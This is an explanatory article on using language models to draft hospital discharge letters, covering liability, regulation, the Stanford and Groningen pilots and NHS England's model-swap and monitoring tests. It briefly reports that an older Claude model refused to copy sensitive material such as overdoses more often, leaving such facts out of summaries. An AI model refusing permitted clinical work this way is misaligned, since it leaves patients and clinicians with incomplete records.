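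Starting with discharge letters also gives patients less chance to object. Cullen (2026), in *Clinicians are using AI scribes, but what happens to your medical data?*, observes that visits to a new doctor now often begin with a question about whether the patient minds AI. Nobody needs to ask that before using AI to draft a discharge letter, and the patient may never find out. At an MHRA workshop on AI for pathology, patient representatives said that people would expect to know if AI had analysed their results. A line in the letter disclosing the use of AI would easily meet that expectation and help the GP know what kind of mistakes to look for.

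### Who answers for a signed letter

Suppose the woman's letter leaves out the shadow, nobody repeats the X-ray, and a year later doctors find advanced lung cancer. Her family wants to know who is responsible.

The doctor who signed the letter is responsible for it, whether a junior colleague, a template or a language model produced the first draft. A family in England would normally claim against the hospital, though, because it is liable for its employees' negligence. NHS hospitals pay such claims through a national scheme. The doctor could still face a complaint to the professional regulator. The GP would probably have a good defence, since nothing in the letter suggested a scan.

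The family would have to show that the doctor failed to take reasonable care, and it isn't yet clear what reasonable care means when AI drafts the letter. One expert might say that a competent doctor compares the draft with the radiology reports before signing, while another might say that no doctor on a busy ward rereads the whole record and that the hospital introduced the tool to spare them that work. If the hospital sent staff emails promoting large time savings, the family's lawyer would want them as evidence.

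NHS England and the MHRA say that users "remain responsible for reviewing, validating and approving" the text before anyone relies on it. They also tell hospital boards to train staff, set up incident reporting and consider automation bias. This clearly assigns the duty to check, but it falls on people with little control over the tool. The signing doctor didn't choose the model and may not be able to see the prompt. If an audit had shown that a hospital's doctors miss half of the errors, the hospital would find it hard to blame one of them for missing another.

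Device law involves the maker more closely in questions of liability, because it requires a risk file recording the dangers the maker foresaw. Tandem's file listed delayed diagnosis. A patient's lawyer, or a hospital trying to recover part of the damages, can ask what the company did about a danger it had identified. A maker outside device law may have no such file, although NHS suppliers must keep a record of hazards under DCB0129. Hospitals have a matching standard, DCB0160, for the software they deploy.

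When device law does not apply, a hospital has to secure by contract what the regulator would otherwise have required. The contract needs to cover incident reports from other customers, notice before a model changes, access to stored drafts, and who pays when a systematic fault harms patients. A large hospital group can negotiate these terms, but a small hospital buying a feature inside its record system will probably sign the vendor's standard contract and take on the responsibility without deliberately deciding to. The Royal College of Physicians warns of this shift from shared responsibility under device law to responsibility resting with individual clinicians and hospitals.

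A new EU directive on product liability, which applies to products sold after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. This will give injured patients another way to claim, because they can sue the maker of a defective tool without proving carelessness. Device rules still help such a claim, because a court can presume that a product is defective if it breaks mandatory safety requirements, and fewer of those requirements apply to a letter tool outside device law. In Britain, it is uncertain whether software on its own counts as a product under the Consumer Protection Act 1987.

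The maker of a certified diagnostic device claims that it can support a diagnosis, and a doctor who followed its advice can point to that claim. The maker of a letter tool claims only that it produces drafts. Doctors may therefore have more legal protection when they rely on a certified diagnostic tool than on an unregulated letter tool, even though hospitals regard letters as the safer place to start.

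### Letters and diagnostic advice by jurisdiction

The regulatory gap between using generative AI for discharge letters and using it for clinical decisions is widest in Britain. In the United States both uses can stay outside device regulation, and in the EU both may need certification.

| Jurisdiction | Drafting a letter for review | Diagnostic advice to a doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Great Britain | Not a device if it adds no new clinical information and the maker makes no medical claims | Device; Class IIa if it allows direct diagnosis |
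| United States | Outside device law if it meets the four criteria, with discharge papers named as an example | Often outside device law or unenforced; a device if it reads images or signals, or supports urgent decisions |
| European Union and Northern Ireland | Unsettled; Sweden's regulator put a comparable scribe in Class IIa at least | Device, Class IIa or higher; usually high-risk under the AI Act |
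| Australia | Exempt if it only documents; eight of 12 scribes examined did more | Device; a 2021 reform exempted some low-risk software from registration |

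## What hospitals gain and what upkeep costs

Hospitals want drafting tools mostly because they expect them to save time. A doctor who starts from a draft should finish the letter sooner, and the GP should get it sooner. Researchers at Stanford and in Groningen have tried this on working wards, where doctors sent the letters to GPs.

### Ten weeks at Stanford

Stanford's pilot ran from 1 August to 11 October 2025, and Grolleau and colleagues published the results in *JAMA Network Open* in May 2026. The tool wrote a new draft for every patient every night, so it produced 1,274 drafts for 384 discharges. The unit's 11 hospital doctors used its text in 219 of the final letters (57%).

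The doctors also rated 100 unedited drafts. They found omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and hallucinations in two. They saw no potential for harm in 88 drafts and a risk of mild harm in 11, which they mostly thought unlikely. One draft seemed likely to cause moderate harm. According to Stanford, it said that the patient had moved from intravenous to oral antibiotics, but not that the nine-day treatment was already over and that the tablets were meant to prevent an unrelated problem. Independent reviewers decided the draft posed no risk, but a GP could have mistaken the tablets for the end of the treatment and let them run out.

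TechTarget reports that most of the omissions were plans for stable long-term conditions, doubts about the diagnosis, or details that the draft mentioned without enough emphasis. The shadow on the X-ray of the woman with pneumonia raises a doubt about her diagnosis, so a draft with this weakness could easily play it down.

The 25% is probably too low, because doctors can report only the omissions they notice, and omissions are the hardest errors for them to notice. The San Francisco reviewers, who checked an older model's drafts against all the notes, found 1.75 omissions per draft. The Stanford sample also leans towards drafts that doctors liked, since they have little reason to fill in a form about a bad draft they threw away. They rated 88 of the 219 drafts they used, but only 12 of the 165 they didn't.

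The doctors' average work exhaustion score, on a scale from 0 to 4, fell from 1.75 before the pilot to 1.20 after it. epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026) gives 1.33 as the standard cutoff for clinically significant burnout, so the average moved from above the cutoff to below it. Only ten doctors answered both surveys, and two of them had higher scores after the pilot.

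### Groningen's drafts, copied and then rewritten

In *Phase 1 Implementation of LLM-generated Discharge Summaries showing high Adoption*, Nadalini, Mehri and colleagues (2026) describe a nine-week pilot in Groningen involving 21 residents and four physician assistants.

| | Stanford | Groningen |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts | 1,274, for 384 discharges | 379 |
| Use | Text used in 57% of final letters | Text copied in 58.5% of admissions, traceable in 29.1% of final letters |
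| Time saved, as users felt it | More than 10 minutes a letter | 86.9% reported spending less time |
| Time saved, as logged | About 3 minutes at most | No reliable measure |
| Workload | Lower average burnout score | 60.9% reported less administrative work |

In about half the cases where someone copied the draft, the researchers could not identify any of the model's text in the final letter. Users may have rewritten the draft thoroughly, which would suggest careful review but less time saved. They may have pasted it in as a reminder and deleted it at the end. Or the matching method may have missed heavily edited sentences. A vendor could honestly report the rate of use as either 58.5%, which counts copied drafts, or 29.1%, which counts final letters with identifiable model text, so a hospital should ask which one the vendor is using.

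The survey percentages are consistent with 23 people answering, 21 of whom wanted to keep using the tool. Nadalini and colleagues write that the time users spend on letters is still difficult to measure, and that future evaluations will need to measure it.

### Why three minutes can feel like ten

At Stanford, the doctors thought they were saving more than ten minutes per letter, and nearly a third of them estimated more than 15. Grolleau and colleagues found no such savings in the record system's logs for the seven doctors whose earlier timings they had. Five became faster, and two became slower by up to a minute and a half. The largest drop in typical time per letter was 2.9 minutes, from 10.7 to 7.8, and even that could be due to chance.

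The researchers think the doctors were reporting effort, since correcting a text is less tiring than composing one, and a less tiring job seems shorter. They describe the main benefit as "cognitive offloading rather than clock-time efficiency". This is plausible, but their data support it only weakly. The doctors' average score on a mental workload questionnaire, scored from 0 to 100, fell from 57.5 to 52.3, which could again be chance. Three of the ten reported a heavier load than before. If the tool relieves mental work, the effect should have been clearest in this questionnaire, although ten people are too few to settle the matter.

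The doctors' memory of the difficult letters may also have contributed. Suppose a tool saves 20 minutes on one letter in ten and nothing on the rest. The average saving is two minutes and the median is zero, but a doctor asked about the tool will remember the 20 minutes. April Liang, the Stanford hospital doctor, found the drafts most useful for complicated patients who had been in hospital a long time and whom she met shortly before they left. She said "I didn't save too much time" with one draft, but it flagged a patient's anaemia, which the GP needed to know about even though it was not the reason for the stay.

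The logs are also imperfect. They recorded about ten minutes for a typical letter before the pilot, while Liang says hers take 15 to 30, so they probably leave out some of the reading that goes into a letter. A good draft may shorten that reading, which the logs would not show. But the logs could also overstate the saving, because the drafts arrived by email and time spent reading them there would not count as time spent on the letter. The real saving could be somewhat larger or smaller than 2.9 minutes, but it is unlikely to be more than ten.

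Controlled experiments haven't found large savings either, except on short notes. The emergency doctors in Seoul halved their writing time, but their notes took only about a minute to write by hand. In the Kyoto trial, *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, a second statistical method found that the small saving on discharge summaries was significant, but also that referral letters took significantly longer to write with a draft. Because the results depend so much on the method, they are a poor basis for a hospital's budget.

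Stanford's letters did not go out sooner either. The time from discharge to a completed letter did not change significantly for six of the seven doctors, and it grew by 4.3 days for the seventh. As at Basildon, slow writing is probably only one cause of delay.

### What pilots of this kind cannot show

Both pilots followed people who could choose whether to use the tool, and neither had a comparison group working without it over the same weeks. Stanford compared the period from August to October with the preceding April to July, but a ward's patients, rota and number of staff on holiday can all change between spring and autumn.

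Burnout scores are especially easy to misread. A group that scores high in one survey will often score lower in the next even without any intervention, because part of the high score came from a bad month. The doctors also knew what the researchers hoped to find, and they had just received a new tool and some attention, all of which could have lowered their scores. The fall of 0.55 points is large enough to take seriously, but a study of ten doctors on one unit with relatively mild cases can't show that the drafts caused it or that it would last.

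The researchers could have tested time savings better with little extra work. The tool already wrote a draft for every patient, so they could have sent the doctors drafts for a random half of the patients and compared the logs. By a common rule of thumb, each half needs 16σ²/δ² letters, where σ is the standard deviation of the time per letter (a measure of how much it varies) and δ is the difference the researchers want to detect. If σ is 8 minutes, which is a guess, detecting a 3-minute difference would take about 114 letters in each half, and the pilot had 384 discharges. Detecting a one-minute saving would take about 1,000 in each half, more than one small unit can supply in ten weeks.

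Burnout would be harder to test because it is measured per doctor rather than per letter. Researchers would have to randomly assign many whole wards or hospitals.

### What the saving buys

A hospital that discharges 30,000 patients a year and saves the full 2.9 minutes on every letter would gain 1,450 hours a year. That is somewhat less than one doctor's working year, and it would be spread over hundreds of doctors in portions too small to use for much. If the doctors' own estimate of ten minutes per letter were right, the total would be 5,000 hours.

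The hospital then has to spend staff time checking the letters. If a clinician audits 100 letters a month against the drafts and the records, at half an hour each, the work takes 600 hours a year, or about two fifths of the logged saving. The hospital must also pay for the software. The half hour is an assumption, and a hospital could audit fewer letters. But if the logs are accurate, saved time alone is a weak reason to buy the tool. Better letters or less exhausted doctors would be stronger reasons, though Grolleau and colleagues warn, according to epocrates, that the benefit to doctors may vanish if hospitals turn it into pressure to see more patients.

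### A tool that changes after its test

Before Stanford's results came out, the hospital had replaced the tool with its record supplier's product. The 88 harmless drafts are little evidence that the new product is safe, because it may use a different model, prompt and selection of notes. Grolleau says the team now plans to build a system for evaluating vendors' tools.

Hospitals that keep the same product face the same problem more gradually, because those that rent a model through a vendor have to move to a new version when the model's maker retires the old one. The new version is often better on average, but it may be worse at something nobody thought to test.

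The most detailed public account of how to handle this is NHS England's report, in the MHRA collection, on its quote-first prototype, Safe Summarisation. NHS England tried out a predetermined change control plan, in which the maker lists the changes it expects to make, the tests each must pass, and what happens if one fails. The maker can then make those changes without seeking new approval each time.

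| What may change | Example | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Replace the model that extracts quotes or writes the summary | More complete and concise, less readable |
| Prompt | Reword instructions on abbreviations or on which quotes to pick | Scores moved in the intended direction |
| Input | Add reference material for the model to consult | Scores recovered after an artificial fall |
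| Monitoring | Change the quality measures or the amount of human review | Not tested |

### Swapping one Claude model for another

NHS England replaced Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a newer Anthropic model. The team first compared the two on paper, including how Anthropic trained them, how they use long inputs and how deeply they reason. It rated each difference as minor, worth monitoring, or serious enough to require validating the tool again, and put none in the last group.

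The older model refused sensitive material more often than the new one, a difference that would be easy to overlook. Hospital notes contain plenty of such material, and if a model refuses to copy a sentence about an overdose, the summary omits the overdose. NHS England's remedy is to run both models on notes about overdoses, self-harm and similar events, and have a clinician review anything that only the new model extracts.

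The team then ran the new version on two weeks of synthetic notes and compared its scores with the old version's. A language model assigned most of the scores, which covered qualities such as completeness, conciseness, readability and whether the notes supported each sentence.

The team used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to decide whether the scores had changed. It compares two whole sets of scores instead of two averages. Suppose 30% of the old model's summaries score below 0.7 for completeness, against 42% of the new model's, a gap of 12 percentage points. The test finds the largest such gap at any score and calculates how often chance alone would produce one at least that big. It can detect that a model has become more erratic even when its average score has stayed the same.

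The new summaries were significantly more complete and more concise, but significantly less readable. The other measures did not differ significantly. Nobody had expected readability to drop. The team read the examples and found that the new model packed in more information, and the grading model's criticisms included instructions that were "precise but packed together".

The swap did not fully meet the criteria NHS England had set beforehand, because readability got significantly worse and no measure was supposed to. The team also expected better scores for whether the notes supported each sentence, but that score was already at its maximum in the 500 repeated runs and could not improve. NHS England concluded that such swaps may be manageable under a plan, and that people have to interpret what a change in the scores means. That is sensible, but it means the decision was not based on the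 thresholds alone, although the point of a plan is to decide in advance.

A further weakness of the test matters more for patients, because "no significant difference" is again taken to mean "no worse". With 100 summaries from each model, the largest gap has to reach about 19 percentage points to be statistically significant on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, so a new model could pass even if it left an important fact out of 12 more summaries in every 100. With 1,000 from each, the threshold falls to about six points. A fixed margin, like the one in Imperial's trial, would protect patients better.

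Small losses can also add up. If five updates each make the summaries slightly less complete, and each loss is too small to detect, the fifth version may be clearly worse than the one the hospital tested. NHS England lists cumulative change among the gaps in current guidance. Comparing each new version with the original as well as with its predecessor would catch some of this decline.

### Forty-nine questions

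NHS England built a set of 49 clinician-written questions to replace its erratic completeness score. For each question, software scores how similar in meaning the answer from the notes is to the answer from the summary. A score above 0.7 counts as strong agreement, and 0.4 to 0.7 counts as a partial match. Anything lower suggests lost or invented information and goes to a human. If the notes contain an answer and the summary doesn't, the score is 0.

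The draft for the woman with pneumonia leaves out her outstanding blood test, so it would score 0 on the question about unresolved issues. If the other 48 answers scored 0.9 each, the average would still be 0.88, well within the top band. The tool can also show results for each question, which is more useful when the concern is one patient. NHS England has not yet settled how to weight the questions by severity, so omitting a cancer follow-up currently counts as much as omitting a detail about appetite.

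Scoring by similarity also risks missing errors. "Repeat X-ray in six weeks" and "repeat X-ray in six months" share nearly all their words and most of their meaning, so this type of software may well rate them as a match. In San Francisco, a similar measure rated unrelated patients' letters as matches.

### The disease that the monitor missed

Notes change over time too, as hospitals encounter new illnesses, drugs and abbreviations. To test whether monitoring would detect this, NHS England added an invented disease to the last two of four weeks of synthetic notes, but the scores did not change.

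NHS England offers two explanations. The model may have summarised an unfamiliar condition adequately, because a sentence such as "admitted with X, feverish, started on fluids" makes sense even to a reader who has never heard of X. Or the model that wrote the summaries and the model that graded them may both have lacked knowledge of X, in which case neither would detect a mistake about it. The scores look the same either way, so a hospital can't use them to tell which explanation is right.

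Completeness fell visibly only when the team deleted the symptoms and other context from those patients' notes, leaving little but the name of the disease. The monitoring then raised a warning, and the scores recovered once the team gave the model a description of the disease. As the team acknowledges, this shows that the monitoring can detect a problem, but under conditions that a ward would rarely produce. They suggest monitoring incoming notes for unfamiliar terms and acting quickly on user complaints.

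The planned test of over-reliance, in which doctors stop checking the tool's output, did not take place because the prototype had no established users. A related project tracked how much clinicians edited the summaries its tool wrote. Edits increased after a change that made the tool worse, so the measure can help detect a bad update. A fall in edits is harder to interpret, because it could mean that the summaries improved or that clinicians were checking them less.

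NHS England openly acknowledges the other gaps. Besides relying on synthetic notes and an uncalibrated grading model, the tests did not involve clinicians under time pressure or a second hospital. The team had also not tested for bias between groups of patients.

Britain's new legal provisions for change control plans also leave a gap, because they cover only devices that an approved body oversees. They exclude Class I devices and letter tools that aren't devices. Most drafting software in Britain will therefore have such a plan only if the maker volunteers one or a customer insists.

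### Who does the checking

Voluntary feedback won't do the job for long. In Brussels, as Yuksel found, users mostly stopped rating answers once the tool had become routine.

The Stanford group has gone further than NHS England in checking its automatic grader. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, the researchers had several language models vote on whether a summary contained the important facts, then compared the votes with doctors' judgements. They report that the models' votes reliably matched expert judgement and propose the method for continuous monitoring. Their multi-step drafting process produced more factual summaries than a single prompt with every model they tried, but it cost more per patient. A hospital that drafts every night pays that higher cost for about three drafts per discharge, most of which never become a letter.

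In *Automating the quality monitoring of a hospital discharge summary improvement project*, Hudson, James and colleagues (2026) worked with letters from an existing improvement programme, where clinicians could not keep up with reading them. They trained models to recognise good content using 1,876 letters that clinicians had graded. Even at five minutes a letter, that is more than 150 hours of grading before the models could score any letters. Automatic monitoring makes each additional check easy, but clinicians would have to repeat part of the grading whenever the letter format or the standard changed.

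### England's national tool

NHS England described Safe Summarisation in July 2026 as a prototype without an established user base. The tool in use is a separate product, the AI Assisted Discharge Summary, which has been drafting parts of real letters at Chelsea and Westminster, a London hospital trust, since August 2025. NHS England is behind both tools. Both run on its Federated Data Platform, which brings together data from hospital systems, and both have used Claude models. But the results on model swaps and invented diseases apply only to the prototype. They show what kind of testing the working tool needs, not how well it would perform.

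The plans for the tool were national almost from the start. Chelsea and Westminster Hospital NHS Foundation Trust was still piloting it when the trust reported on a ministerial visit on 13 August 2025 and mentioned the government's commitment to roll out AI for discharge summaries. National Health Executive, a trade magazine, reported that a nationwide launch depended on successful trials. Wes Streeting, then health secretary, called the tool potentially transformational and said it would free up beds. That claim goes well beyond anything the Stanford or Groningen pilots measured.

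Doctors' organisations have been more cautious. According to Digital Health News, the platform's Check and Challenge Group, an outside panel that includes the Royal College of GPs, saw a demonstration in September 2025. Members asked whether the MHRA had classified the tool as a medical device, and worried that it might lose clinically relevant information. One pointed out that using patients' data to validate a tool under development does not clearly count as direct care. The group wanted more evidence of safety, and formal regulation, before any further deployment. The platform's team replied that it was still discussing classification with the MHRA and that several validation steps limited the risk of losing information.

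In March 2026 the College called for an independent evaluation, and the British Medical Association, the doctors' trade union, said it had received assurances that a human would sign off every letter but remained concerned about the speed of the introduction. The union is right not to treat sign-off as enough, because nearly half of the errors that researchers tracked in the children's emergency department trial remained after a doctor had signed.

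The tool's Class I status has since partly settled the question of its classification. EMJ's *NHS England Rolls Out AI Discharge Summary Tool* (2026) reports that by late April it was also live at a second trust, Central and North West London. That trust mainly provides mental health and community care, so its notes and letters probably look quite different from those of a general hospital, and the results of a test at Chelsea and Westminster might not apply there. The expansion is small, but it came less than two months after the doctors repeated their demand for independent evidence.

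The College's question is about this tool in use on busy wards, and Imperial College London's large study can't answer it. Imperial developed its own application with another model, and Yesil points out that doctors judged its drafts retrospectively, not during live shifts.

A national launch is a good opportunity to answer this question. NHS England cannot install the tool in every hospital on the same day, so it could choose the order at random. Researchers could then compare hospitals that had started with those still waiting, over the same months and under the same winter pressures. They could count late letters, omissions, logged minutes and calls from GPs to the ward, and include enough doctors to measure burnout properly. This method adds little to the cost of the launch, but it works only while many hospitals are still waiting.

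NHS England's *Artificial Intelligence Assisted Discharge Summary (AI Assisted DSUM) FDP product privacy notice* names the American data company Palantir as the supplier of both the platform and the technology the tool uses. On 16 November 2026 the government announced that Palantir's contract will end in March 2029. *WIN* (2026), by Good Law Project, which campaigned for this outcome, quotes the health minister James Frith on ending "over-dependence" on one supplier and says the transition begins in January. A new tender will start in late 2027, according to Stan's *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now* (2026).

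If the national plan goes ahead, hospitals could be adopting the drafting tool during the two years in which NHS England prepares to move it to a new platform. The model behind it will probably change in that time too. Safe Summarisation faces the same move, and NHS England would have to rebuild its change control, which was designed around the current platform's audit logs and controlled releases. An evaluation that begins in 2027 could still guide the launch, but hospitals would need to repeat at least part of it on the new platform before relying on the result.
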